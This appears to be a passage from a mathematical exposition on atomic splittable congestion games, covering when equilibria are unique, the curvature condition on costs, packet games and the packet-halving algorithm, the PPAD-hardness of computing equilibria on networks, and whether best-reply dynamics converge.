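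- With two players, the equilibrium is unique for all costs exactly when the network does not contain four junctions joined pairwise by six separate paths. The players may have different origins and destinations.
- With more players of only two types, all with the same origin and destination, the network must be series-parallel.
- With more than two types, it must belong to a generalised version of the nearly parallel class.

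With common unit costs, two hauliers on the network with towns A and B have only one equilibrium, even if they start from different places. The six-road network in the previous section contains four junctions, each joined to the other three, so its shape alone does not guarantee a unique equilibrium.

Their proof compares two equilibria by looking at how each player's traffic changes from the first to the second. Since a player's weight is fixed, her changes form flows around cycles, with increases on some roads and decreases on others. Suppose that, along one such cycle, the total load never changes in the opposite direction to her own traffic. Her marginal cost then rises on the stretches where she adds traffic and falls on the stretches where she removes it. In the first equilibrium she uses the stretches where she later removes traffic, so their total marginal cost is no higher than that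 of the other stretches. After the changes it must be strictly lower. But in the second equilibrium she uses the stretches where she added traffic, so their total marginal cost can't be the higher one, which is a contradiction. A network therefore has a unique equilibrium if its shape forces at least one player to have such a cycle.

### Monotone marginal costs

Conditions on the costs can guarantee uniqueness on every network. With μᵢₑ(x) again for player i's marginal cost on resource e at the profile x, the map from profiles to marginal costs is *monotone* if

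Σᵢ Σₑ (μᵢₑ(x) − μᵢₑ(y)) · (xᵢₑ − yᵢₑ) ≥ 0 for all profiles x and y.

It is *strictly monotone* if the sum is positive whenever x and y differ. For a function of one variable, monotone means nondecreasing and strictly monotone means strictly increasing.

A game with a strictly monotone map has only one equilibrium. Suppose that x and y are both equilibria. The variational inequality at x, applied to a switch to y, gives

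Σᵢ Σₑ μᵢₑ(x) · (yᵢₑ − xᵢₑ) ≥ 0,

and the one at y, applied to a switch to x, gives

Σᵢ Σₑ μᵢₑ(y) · (xᵢₑ − yᵢₑ) ≥ 0.

Adding them shows that the sum in the definition of monotonicity is at most 0. If the map is strictly monotone, x and y must be equal.

When each user is negligible, unit costs replace marginal costs, and the sum becomes Σₑ (cₑ(xₑ) − cₑ(yₑ)) · (xₑ − yₑ). No term is negative if the unit costs are nondecreasing. With large players, the sum uses marginal costs and can be negative even when every unit cost is convex and strictly increasing.

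To see how, suppose that player 1 is alone on a resource with load s. She removes a small amount ε, and each of the other n − 1 players adds 2ε/(n − 1), so the load rises by ε. Player 1's marginal cost rises by ε · c′ because the unit cost is higher and falls by ε · c′ because she has less there. It also rises by ε · s · c″ because the slope is steeper. The net change is ε · s · c″, an increase, although her own amount has fallen. Each of the others has an increase of ε · c′ · (1 + 2/(n − 1)). Multiplying each change in marginal cost by the change in that player's amount and adding up gives, to leading order,

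ε² · [2(n + 1)/(n − 1) · c′(s) − s · c″(s)].

If this is negative, the map is not monotone. Harks proves in his July 2026 paper that if the bracket is nonnegative at every load, no other combination of changes can make the sum negative.

### The exact condition on costs

Harks turns this calculation into a theorem about classes of cost functions. Every function in such a class must be twice continuously differentiable and nondecreasing, with x · c(x) convex. The class must also be closed under positive affine transformations, so if it contains c, it also contains αc + β for every positive α and every real β.

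For such a class, every game with n players, compact convex strategy sets and costs from the class has exactly one equilibrium if and only if every cost c in the class satisfies two conditions:

- x · c″(x) ≤ [2(n + 1)/(n − 1)] · c′(x) at every load x;
- c(x) + x · c′(x) is strictly increasing.

The second condition excludes ties. If c + x · c′ were constant over some interval, a player alone on the resource could have an interval of optimal amounts. Together the two conditions make the map strictly monotone, which proves uniqueness.

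The closure assumption matters for the converse because the curvature condition involves only c′ and c″, while whether a profile is an equilibrium also depends on the level of the costs. When a cost violates the condition, Harks adds a constant to it so that a profile where monotonicity fails becomes an equilibrium, and shows that the game has another. On a road, this constant could be a toll or the travel time when the road is empty. He also proves the theorem restricted to directed networks, where the games with several equilibria can have positive costs and no directed loops.

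For the power c(x) = xᵈ, the ratio x · c″/c′ is d − 1 at every positive load. The curvature condition becomes

d ≤ (3n + 1)/(n − 1).

| Number of players | Highest power allowed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.33 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 3.44 |
| 100 | 3.04 |

The limit falls towards 3 but never reaches it, so powers up to 3 satisfy the condition for any number of players. A polynomial with nonnegative coefficients satisfies the condition if each of its powers does. Road formulas of degree 4 therefore guarantee a unique equilibrium on any network with up to five players, but with six or more players, some networks have several equilibria.

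The same numbers had appeared earlier in sufficient conditions for uniqueness. In 1993, Orda and colleagues applied Rosen's uniqueness condition to two users with polynomial costs and found that it holds up to degree 7 but fails from degree 8. In *Competitive Routing in Networks With Polynomial Costs* (2002), Altman, Başar and colleagues proved uniqueness for n players on any network with costs of the form axᵖ + b, where p is below (3n + 1)/(n − 1) and may differ from road to road. Harks adds the case where p equals this limit, which extends uniqueness for degree 4 from four players to five. He also shows that costs above the limit do produce games with several equilibria, so the limit is not an artefact of the method.

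Some non-polynomial costs, such as log(1 + x), satisfy the condition for every number of players. Exponential costs do not, because x · c″/c′ for exp(φx) is φx, which has no upper limit. So although exponential costs with a common exponent guarantee that unsplittable players have an equilibrium, they do not guarantee that splittable players have only one.

For the queueing delay 1/(C − x), the ratio is 2x/(C − x), which also grows without limit as x approaches C. Rosen's condition still helps on lightly loaded networks, because it lets us multiply each player's costs by a separate constant. Orda and colleagues use this to show that two players have a unique equilibrium if their combined weight is at most the capacity of each link.

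### Three players with three equilibria

A three-player case of Harks's construction shows several equilibria with costs that everyone shares. There are three resources, each with unit cost

c(t) = 119/150 + t⁶/6.

At a load of t = 1, c = 0.96, c′ = 1 and c″ = 5. The ratio t · c″/c′ is therefore 5, which exceeds the limit of 4 for three players.

Player i puts 0.98 − θᵢ on resource i and 0.01 + θᵢ on each of the other two, and chooses θᵢ between −1/200 and 1/200. For example, the resources could be three roads joining three towns, with traffic in both directions adding to the same load. Each player has a weight of 0.99 to move between a different pair of towns. She divides it between the direct road, which is resource i, and a detour over the other two, and a contract requires her to send between 0.005 and 0.015 by the detour.

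If all three players choose the same θ, the load on every resource is (0.98 − θ) + 2(0.01 + θ) = 1 + θ. A player who raises her own θᵢ slightly adds to her amount on two resources and reduces it on one. Her cost changes at the rate

D(θ) = 2[c + (0.01 + θ)c′] − [c + (0.98 − θ)c′] = c − (0.96 − 3θ)c′,

with c and c′ taken at the load 1 + θ.

| θ for all players | Load | c | c′ | D(θ) | Each player's cost |
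|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/200 | 0.995 | 0.95506 | 0.97525 | 0.0042 | 0.950 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0 | 0.960 |
| 1/200 | 1.005 | 0.96506 | 1.02525 | −0.0038 | 0.970 |

All three profiles are equilibria. At θ = 0, the rate is zero, so each player's cost is at its minimum, because it is convex in her own θᵢ. At θ = −1/200 and θ = 1/200, each player's θᵢ is at an end of its allowed range, and moving it inward would raise her cost.

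The players' choices reinforce each other. When players 2 and 3 both send a little more traffic by their detours, the load on player 1's direct road rises, while the loads on the two roads of her detour stay the same. Nearly all her traffic is on the direct road, so the steeper slope there raises her marginal cost sharply, and she moves traffic to her detour. This adds load to the other two players' direct roads.

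The narrow limits on θᵢ simplify the calculation, but the game has several equilibria without them. If each player can divide her 0.99 units freely, the same formula gives equilibria in which everyone sends 0, 0.01 or about 0.090 by the detour. Each player's cost is 0.941, 0.960 or 1.143, respectively. In the last equilibrium each player's cost is about 21% higher than in the first, but no player can lower her cost by returning to the direct road on her own.

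### Counting equilibria with signs

Harks proves that the other equilibria exist without finding them. He uses a general rule that, with a suitable choice of sign (+1 or −1) for each equilibrium, the signs add up to 1. An equilibrium with sign −1 therefore cannot be the only one.

The rule is easiest to see when the joint strategy space is an interval. As in the proof by Brouwer's theorem, let g(x) be the feasible point nearest to x − μ(x), so that the equilibria are the points where x − g(x) = 0. The function x − g(x) is at most 0 at the left end of the interval and at least 0 at the right end. If it crosses zero at every equilibrium rather than just touching it, it crosses upwards once more than downwards, so counting upward crossings as +1 and downward crossings as −1 gives a total of 1.

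In higher dimensions, the sign of an equilibrium is the sign of the determinant of the derivative of x − g(x) there, provided this determinant exists and is not zero. To find the total of the signs, one can gradually deform g into a constant function, which has a single fixed point with sign +1. The total can change only if a fixed point leaves the strategy space during the deformation, and none does, so the total for the original game is also 1.

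In the three-player game at θ = 0, the derivative of player i's cost with respect to θᵢ rises by 11 per unit of θᵢ and falls by 5.9 per unit of each other player's θ. When all three players change θ equally, the combined effect is 11 − 5.9 − 5.9 = −0.8. When their changes add up to zero, it is 11 + 5.9 = 16.9, and there are two independent changes of this kind. The determinant has the sign of −0.8 × 16.9 × 16.9, so the equilibrium has sign −1 and there must be others. At each of the two outer equilibria, every player strictly prefers the end of her interval, so g is constant nearby and the sign is +1. The three signs add up to 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

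The same calculation works for any number of players and any cost that violates the curvature condition at some load. It also implies that if every equilibrium of a game has a sign, the number of equilibria is odd. In Richman and Shimkin's example, every player strictly prefers her route in both equilibria in the table, so both have sign +1. The game must therefore have at least one more equilibrium.

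### Polymatroids need no curvature condition

The curvature condition remains necessary for directed networks in general, but some other kinds of strategy set guarantee uniqueness without it. In a November 2026 paper, Harks proves that the equilibrium is unique when every player's strategy set is a polymatroid base polytope, the kind of set defined by submodular limits on groups of resources. Parallel links are a special case. The unit costs must be continuously differentiable, strictly increasing and convex, but they can be arbitrarily steep and can differ between players.

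Harks and Timmermans had proved this in 2018 for a smaller class of polymatroids. They also showed that the result does not extend far beyond matroids. If there are at least three players and no player's allowable sets form the bases of a matroid, one can choose how the players' sets overlap and what costs each player has so that several equilibria exist. Their example uses the same triangle of direct roads and detours.

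The proof for polymatroids extends the idea of the parallel-link proof. Let x and y be two equilibria with different loads, and let S be the set of resources with a lower load in x than in y. Some player i must have less on S in x than in y. An exchange property of polymatroids then provides a small change in her strategy that

- adds only to resources in S on which she has less in x than in y;
- takes only from resources outside S on which she has more in x than in y;
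- is possible for her at x, and possible in reverse at y.

On the resources that receive weight, both the load and her own amount are lower in x than in y, so her marginal cost is lower in x. On the resources that lose weight, the load is at least as high in x and her own amount is higher, so her marginal cost is higher in x. The first-order change in her cost from moving this weight is therefore strictly lower at x than at y. This is a contradiction, because the first-order change must be at least zero at x, where moving the weight cannot reduce her cost, and at most zero at y, where the reverse move cannot reduce it. If x and y have the same loads but different individual amounts, the same argument works with S as the set of resources on which one player has less in x.

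Monotonicity requires a limit on curvature because the sum in its definition includes every resource, even those where the load has risen and a player's own amount has fallen. On such a resource, her marginal cost can rise or fall, depending on how steep the cost function has become. The exchange argument uses only resources where the direction of the change is certain, so it works for any convex cost.

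The triangle does not allow such exchanges, because moving a unit from the direct road to the detour removes one unit of load and adds two. The loads on all three roads can therefore be higher in one equilibrium than in another. In a polymatroid, each player's amounts add up to the same total, so a higher load on one resource means a lower load on another.

Sometimes a player has to exchange several resources at once. Suppose a broadcaster connects four towns with a tree of three links. One tree consists of the links 12, 13 and 24, and another of 14, 23 and 34, where each number names the two towns that a link joins. Let S contain the links 12, 14 and 23. The exchange must replace 13 or 24 in the first tree with 14 or 23, and do the reverse in the second tree. Each of the four possible single swaps creates a triangle in one of the trees, but swapping 13 and 24 for 14 and 23 together leaves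 two trees. The 2018 proof relied on exchanges between single pairs of resources, so it did not cover all matroids.

The costs still have to be differentiable. Harks and Timmermans describe two players with weight 1 who share one resource and have a private resource each. The private resources have unit cost 4x, and the shared one has unit cost x up to a load of 1 and 10x − 9 above it. Any profile with a load of exactly 1 on the shared resource is an equilibrium if each player contributes between 7/18 and 11/18. The contributions of 1/3 and 2/3 that they name lie just outside this range. Because of the kink, adding traffic to the shared resource costs a player much more than she would save by removing the same amount, so neither player moves.

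## Weights divisible into packets, and how an equilibrium is computed

Many weights can be divided only into whole units. A haulier can divide 10 truckloads among her routes, for example, but she cannot split a truckload. In a *packet game*, each player may divide her weight only into multiples of a fixed packet size k. A player with a weight of k cannot divide it at all, while a player with a weight of 1,000k can divide hers almost freely. Packet games therefore lie between unsplittable and splittable games. Some algorithms find the exact equilibrium of a splittable game by solving packet games with smaller and smaller packets.

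### When a packet game has an equilibrium

With packets, a player's strategies are isolated points again, so Kakutani's theorem guarantees only a mixed equilibrium. In 1973, Rosenthal published both his existence theorem and a network game with whole units that has no pure equilibrium. A pure equilibrium does exist if all players have the same affine unit costs. The exact potential for such costs changes by the same amount as a player's cost whenever that player changes strategy, including by moving whole packets. Since there are finitely many profiles, one of them minimizes the potential, and that profile is a pure equilibrium.

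Tran-Thanh, Polukarov and colleagues, in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria* (2011), extended this to nonlinear costs for players who spread their packets over single resources, such as parallel links. They proved that a pure equilibrium always exists if unit costs are convex and increasing, though neither property alone guarantees one.

In the first counterexample, the unit costs are convex but not increasing. One link costs 12, 5 or 7 per packet when it carries one, two or three packets, and the other costs 10, 6 or 10. A heavy player has two packets and a light player has one. The heavy player's best reply is always to put both packets on the link without the light player. The light player then does better by joining her, so she moves both packets to the other link again.

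The second counterexample has increasing costs that are not convex. Each of two identical links costs 3, 8, 10 or 12 per packet at loads of one, two, three or four, and the heavy player now has three packets. Adding a second packet to a link that she has to herself raises her cost by 2 × 8 − 3 = 13. If the light player's packet is also there, adding a second packet raises her cost by only 2 × 10 − 8 = 12. So she puts two packets on the light player's link and one on the other, the light player moves to the less crowded link, and the heavy player follows. With convex increasing costs, another player's packet never lowers the cost of adding a packet to a link, so this kind of cycle cannot arise.

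The second example also shows that a game with no equilibrium when weights are divided into packets can have one when they are freely divisible. The product of load and unit cost is 3, 16, 30 and 48 at the four loads, and these values rise by larger and larger steps. Joining these values by straight lines gives a continuous, nondecreasing unit cost that meets the weaker condition of the existence theorem for splittable weights. With freely divisible weights, the game has an equilibrium in which each player puts half her weight on each link.

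Even when convex increasing costs guarantee an equilibrium, players who keep making improvements may never reach one. Tran-Thanh and colleagues describe two players with 14 and 36 packets on five links. In the starting profile, player 1 has 1, 10 and 3 packets on links 1, 3 and 5, and player 2 has 1, 25 and 10 packets on links 2, 3 and 5. Each step below moves one packet.

| Step | Player | Move | Her cost before and after |
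|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | link 1 to link 3 | 137, 136 |
| 2 | 2 | link 2 to link 3 | 710, 706 |
| 3 | 1 | link 3 to link 4 | 279, 278 |
| 4 | 2 | link 3 to link 5 | 368, 367 |
| 5 | 1 | link 4 to link 5 | 266, 258 |
| 6 | 2 | link 5 to link 2 | 697, 695 |
| 7 | 1 | link 5 to link 1 | 138, 137 |

After the seventh step, every packet is back where it started, so no potential function can decrease with every improvement in this game. The existence proof therefore cannot rely on one. Tran-Thanh and colleagues instead show that, from any profile, some sequence of single-packet moves leads to an equilibrium.

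### Smaller packets on two links

In the example with unit costs x on link a and x + 1 on link b, player 1 has weight 1 and player 2 has weight 2. With packets of size 1, the game has two equilibria. In one, each player puts one unit on link a, and in the other, player 1 uses only link b and player 2 uses only link a. With freely divisible weights, the only equilibrium has player 1 putting 2/3 on link a and player 2 putting 7/6 there.

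In the profile (0, 2), player 2's cost is 4. Moving one unit to link b would leave her cost unchanged, so she has no reason to move it. Moving half a unit would lower her cost to 3.5, but packets of size 1 do not allow this. Larger packets allow fewer deviations, so a profile can be stable with them even if it would not be stable with smaller packets.

With packets of size k, a player compares what she saves by removing a packet from one link with what it costs her to add a packet to another. Suppose a link has unit cost αx + β at load x, and let s be its load plus her own amount there. Removing a packet saves her α(s − k) + β per unit, and adding one costs her α(s + k) + β per unit. A profile on parallel links is a packet equilibrium if and only if no player's saving on a link she uses exceeds her cost of adding a packet to another link. As k approaches zero, both quantities approach her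 marginal cost αs + β.

### Halving the packets

One could compute a packet equilibrium by starting with no traffic and adding packets one at a time. After a player adds a packet to her lowest-cost link, only players on that link can gain by moving, and a best reply is to move a single packet away. The link that receives this packet then has one extra, so the same thing can happen there. If players always move the packet they most recently placed on a link, each packet's marginal cost falls with every move it makes, so the moves must end.

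This is slow when there are many packets. The known bound on the running time grows with the cube of the number of packets, so a player with a billion packets would contribute a factor of 10²⁷. Harks and Tan-Timmermans (2016), in *Equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games*, avoid this by starting with coarse packets and repeatedly halving them, which takes about 30 halvings for a billion packets.

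Their algorithm starts with a packet size larger than every weight, so that nobody can send anything and the empty profile is an equilibrium. It then repeats three steps:

1. Cut every packet in half. The loads stay the same, but players can now make smaller moves, so the profile may no longer be an equilibrium.
2. Repair the equilibrium by letting players move the smaller packets.
3. If a player still has at least one packet's worth of unplaced weight, add a packet for her and repair the equilibrium again.

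In the two-link example, the algorithm first places player 2's whole weight on link a as one packet of size 2. The algorithm then halves the packet size, and player 2 moves one of her two packets to link b, which lowers her cost from 4 to 3. Player 1 can now place her packet of size 1, and she puts it on link a, where her cost is lower. The result is the equilibrium (1, 1). All the weight is now in place, and each further halving needs at most one move.

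| Packet size | Repair | Amounts on link a |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | none | 1, 1 |
| 1/4 | player 1 moves a packet to link b | 3/4, 1 |
| 1/8 | player 2 moves a packet to link a | 3/4, 9/8 |
| 1/16 | player 1 moves a packet to link b | 11/16, 9/8 |
| 1/32 | player 2 moves a packet to link a | 11/16, 37/32 |
| 1/64 | player 1 moves a packet to link b | 43/64, 37/32 |

The last pair is about (0.672, 1.156), and the exact equilibrium is about (0.667, 1.167).

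Repairing the equilibrium from scratch in a large game would again involve a huge number of packets, so the algorithm freezes most of each player's traffic. With n players and m links, it leaves at most 2m²nk of a player's traffic on each link free to move, where k is the packet size before halving. That is at most 4m³n small packets per player, however large her weight. The frozen traffic adds a fixed amount to the unit cost of the free packets. If y is the frozen load on a link and yᵢ is player i's part of it, the unit cost of her free packets keeps the slope α, but its constant rises from β to β + α(y + yᵢ).

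If all of a player's free packets had left a link, she might still profit from moving some of her frozen packets off it, and the algorithm would miss that move. Each player therefore needs enough free packets that some always remain on any link where she has frozen ones. The algorithm can guarantee this because equilibria for consecutive packet sizes lie close together.

### How close packet equilibria are

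Suppose that x is an equilibrium for packets of size k and y is an equilibrium of the same game for packets of size h = k/2. Harks and Tan-Timmermans prove that no link's load differs between them by more than

n(m − 1)(k + h).

Suppose instead that some link's load were higher in x by more than this. Some player would then place over (m − 1)(k + h) more, in total, on the links whose load is at least as high in x. There are at most m − 1 such links, so her amount on one of them, e, is higher by more than k + h. Because her weight is fixed, her amount is also lower by more than k + h on some link f whose load is lower in x.

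Let s and s′ be the load plus her own amount in x and in y. Then sₑ − k is greater than sₑ′ + h, and s_f + k is less than s_f′ − h. At x she does not want to move a packet from e to f, so

αₑ(sₑ′ + h) + βₑ < αₑ(sₑ − k) + βₑ ≤ α_f(s_f + k) + β_f < α_f(s_f′ − h) + β_f.

The first and last terms show that at y she would gain by moving a small packet from f to e. This contradicts the assumption that y is an equilibrium. The same argument works if the load is higher in y. Each strict inequality compares amounts on a single link, so the bound does not depend on the slopes or constants, which may differ between players.

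As h tends to zero, y approaches the splittable equilibrium, so the loads in a packet equilibrium are within n(m − 1)k of the exact loads. In the example with k = 1/64, this bound is about 0.031, and the actual error is about 0.005.

For affine costs with rational coefficients, the algorithm can then find the exact equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player puts at least a minimum amount, computable from the input, on every link she uses. Once the packets are small enough, the algorithm can therefore tell from the packet equilibrium which links each player uses in the exact one. Her marginal costs on these links must be equal and her amounts must add up to her weight, which gives a system of linear equations.

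### From parallel links to polymatroids

In November 2026, Harks extended packet-halving to all polymatroid base polytopes whose limits are integers. On parallel links, a player can move a packet from any link she uses to any other, but in a polymatroid, the limits on groups of resources may prevent such a move or require several packets to move together.

To compare two packet equilibria, Harks uses an exchange theorem that Oki and Schwarcz proved in 2025. It supplies a large set of changes that a player could make at one equilibrium and reverse at the other. He pairs these changes into single-packet moves that are possible at each equilibrium, and the pairs link up into cycles. If the load plus her own amount differed by more than k + h on every resource of a cycle, the inequalities above would make a marginal cost strictly increase all the way round and return to its starting value. Every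 cycle therefore contains a resource where the difference is small. Counting these resources gives a bound for a packet equilibrium xᵏ and the splittable equilibrium x\*:

|load in xᵏ − load in x\*| ≤ [nm(m + 1)/2] · k on every resource.

When two companies store files on three servers, the loads differ by at most 12 packets. A single player's amount on a resource differs by at most (m − 1)(nm(m + 1)/2 + 1)k, which is 26 packets in this example. These bounds require affine costs with positive slopes and a packet size that divides every limit exactly.

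Coarse packets violate the last condition, since a packet of size 2 does not fit within a limit of 1. Rounding the limits up can break submodularity. For example, if a player may put at most one unit on each of four resources, every set has a limit equal to its size. With packets of size 2, the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3} each keep a limit of 2, while the limit of their union rounds up from 3 to 4 and that of their intersection from 1 to 2. The last two limits add up to 6, but submodularity allows at most 4. To fix this, Harks adds k|S|(2m − |S|) to the rounded limit of each set S, then caps all limits at the player's total weight, rounded down to whole packets. The corrected limits are submodular at every packet size. For packets of size 1 or smaller, the algorithm uses the original limits.

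The algorithm finds the exact equilibrium by recovering exact fractions from approximate amounts. Harks calculates a number D that no denominator in the equilibrium can exceed. Two different fractions with denominators up to D are at least 1/D² apart, so if the error is below 1/(2D²), only one such fraction is close enough to be the exact value. If we knew in the two-link example that no denominator exceeds 6, an error below 1/72 would be enough. The only fractions with denominators up to 6 that lie within 1/72 of the approximate amounts 43/64 and 37/32 are the exact values, 2/3 and 7/6.

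The resulting algorithm computes the exact equilibrium in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. The unit costs must be affine with rational coefficients and positive slopes, but they may differ between players. The proven worst-case bound is far too large to be a practical guarantee. For each halving, it allows a number of submodular function minimisations proportional to n⁶m²³, and with ten resources, m²³ alone is 10²³. Harks leaves open how far one can lower this bound.

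### Why networks are harder

Kakutani's theorem gives no procedure for finding an equilibrium, but it rests on Brouwer's theorem, one proof of which includes a search. For a continuous function from a triangle to itself, the proof divides the triangle into many small ones and labels each corner 1, 2 or 3 according to the direction in which the function moves it. The search is for a small triangle with all three labels, because such a triangle lies near a point that the function hardly moves.

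Each side whose ends are labelled 1 and 2 can be treated as a door. A small triangle with all three labels has exactly one door, and every other small triangle has two doors or none. With suitable labels on the boundary, only one door leads in from outside. A walk that enters there and leaves each triangle by its other door never visits a triangle twice and cannot get back out, so it must end in a triangle with all three labels. The walk may be extremely long, because each extra binary digit of precision multiplies the number of triangles by four.

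The complexity class *PPAD* consists of search problems that can be expressed as finding an end of a path through a set of states. There may be exponentially many states, but the states before and after any given one can be computed quickly. One end of a path is known, and the task is to find another end. A solution always exists because the known path must stop somewhere. A problem is *PPAD-complete* if it belongs to PPAD and every other problem in PPAD can be translated into it. Finding a mixed equilibrium of a two-player finite game is PPAD-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

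Klimm and Warode proved that computing an equilibrium on a network with affine, player-specific costs is PPAD-complete too, even with only two players and a planar network. The costs are the same as in the polynomial-time result for polymatroids, so the difficulty comes from the routes. Klimm and Warode also give an example of such a game with infinitely many equilibria.

One can show that the problem belongs to PPAD by multiplying all weights by λ and following the equilibrium as λ increases from 0 to 1. As long as each player keeps using the same links, the amounts sent along them change linearly with λ. The two-link example, with weights λ and 2λ, has three stages.

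| λ | Links in use | Player 1 on link a | Player 2 on link a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/5 | both players use only link a | λ | 2λ |
| 1/5 to 1/3 | player 2 also uses link b | λ | (3λ + 1)/4 |
| 1/3 to 1 | both players use both links | (3λ + 1)/6 | λ + 1/6 |

At λ = 1, the last row gives 2/3 and 7/6. Each stage corresponds to one state on the path, and the next state begins when a player starts or stops using a road. With player-specific costs on a network, λ sometimes has to decrease before it can increase again, and the number of stages can be exponential. When all players have the same affine costs, λ never has to decrease except in certain degenerate cases.

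When the affine costs are common to all players, the equilibrium minimises a convex potential, so standard convex programming can approximate it to any precision. This more direct method works on any network and also for identical players with convex costs.

### Algorithms for convex costs

With curved costs, the equilibrium amounts can be irrational, so an algorithm can aim only for an approximation. Harks and Timmermans (2018), in *Computing Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games with Convex Costs*, calculate a packet size at which no player in a packet equilibrium could save more than ε by dividing her weight freely. It is roughly

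k = ε / (2m²Lδ(δ + 1)),

where δ is the largest weight and L limits how fast the unit costs and their slopes can change. In the two-link example, a guarantee of ε = 0.01 requires packets of size 1/4,800. A guarantee ten times as precise needs ten times as many packets, and the bound on the running time grows by a factor of about a thousand. The proximity bounds above rely on affine costs, so they do not justify the faster halving method here.

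Bhaskar and Lolakapuri take another approach for parallel links with common convex costs. They search for the players' marginal costs instead of their amounts. Suppose that the marginal costs M₁, …, Mₙ are known. If a set S of players uses a link with load x, adding up their equations c(x) + xᵢc′(x) = Mᵢ gives

|S| · c(x) + x · c′(x) = Σ Mᵢ, summed over the players in S.

The left side increases with x, so this equation determines the load, and each player's amount is then (Mᵢ − c(x))/c′(x). With M₁ = 5/2 and M₂ = 3 in the two-link example, the equation for link a is 3x = 11/2, so the load is 11/6 and the players' amounts are 2/3 and 7/6. On link b their amounts are 1/3 and 5/6, so each player's amounts add up to the required weight, 1 for the first player and 2 for the second.

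If the guessed marginal costs are wrong, the calculated weights won't match the players' actual weights. Raising one player's marginal cost raises her calculated weight and never raises anyone else's, so the algorithm can find the right values by repeated bisection. It nests one bisection per player, so its running time is exponential in the number of players. Bhaskar and Lolakapuri's second algorithm is exponential in the number of links instead. Each algorithm is fast when the relevant number is small and fixed.

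They also show that, on general networks, it is NP-hard to decide whether there is an equilibrium in which no player's cost exceeds a given limit. Klimm and Warode's result instead concerns the difficulty of finding any equilibrium. For common, nonlinear polynomial costs on general networks, it is not yet known how hard it is to find one.

### Whether players reach equilibrium by themselves

An efficient algorithm does not show that players would find the equilibrium on their own. Orda and colleagues proved in 1993 that two users who share two parallel links and take turns making best replies always converge to it. For smooth convex costs with positive slopes, a short calculation shows why. Let a player with weight w put q on the first link, and let D be her marginal cost there minus her marginal cost on the second. If she increases q, D rises at the rate

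2c₁′ + q · c₁″ + 2c₂′ + (w − q) · c₂″.

If the other player moves weight to the first link, D rises at the rate

c₁′ + q · c₁″ + c₂′ + (w − q) · c₂″.

The second rate is smaller, so to make D zero again she has to move less weight away than the other player moved in. Each reply is smaller than the one before by at least some fixed proportion, so the players' allocations converge.

With more players, the order of moves matters. Suppose that four players of weight 1 share two links with unit cost x, and that all of them reply at the same time. In equilibrium, each puts half a unit on each link. If each starts with 0.6 on the first link, each then puts 0.35 on it, followed by 0.725, 0.1625 and 1. From then on, all four players switch their entire weight from one link to the other in every round. Each overcorrects because she expects the others to stay where they are. If they took turns instead,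 every improvement would lower the potential function for affine costs, and they would converge to the equilibrium.

In his July 2026 paper, Harks studies a more gradual process, the *Frank–Wolfe dynamics*. Each player finds the strategy that would cost her least if her marginal costs stayed at their current values, and continuously shifts her present strategy towards it. On parallel links, she moves weight from all other links to the one with the lowest marginal cost. She does not have to compute a best reply or know the other players' individual strategies.

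Harks shows that this process approaches the set of equilibria from any starting point if every unit cost satisfies the curvature condition for uniqueness, because that condition makes the marginal costs monotone.

He also proves a converse for a version of the process in which each player minimises her cost plus a small penalty, (η/2) times the sum of the squares of her amounts. The penalty favours spreading traffic out and slightly changes the process's resting points. Suppose a class of costs is closed under positive scaling and the addition of constants, and one of its members violates the curvature condition. Then some game with costs from the class has an unstable resting point. With three players and polynomial costs with nonnegative coefficients, instability first becomes possible at degree 6.

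The earlier three-player game with three equilibria has costs of this degree. If all three players start near its middle equilibrium but send slightly more by their detours, the original dynamics lead them to the equilibrium with the highest cost for everyone.

The penalised process is more stable on parallel links. If all players can use the same links, every resting point at which each player uses every link is locally stable, even when the costs violate the curvature condition. Players return to such a point exponentially fast after a small disturbance. The result does not cover large disturbances.
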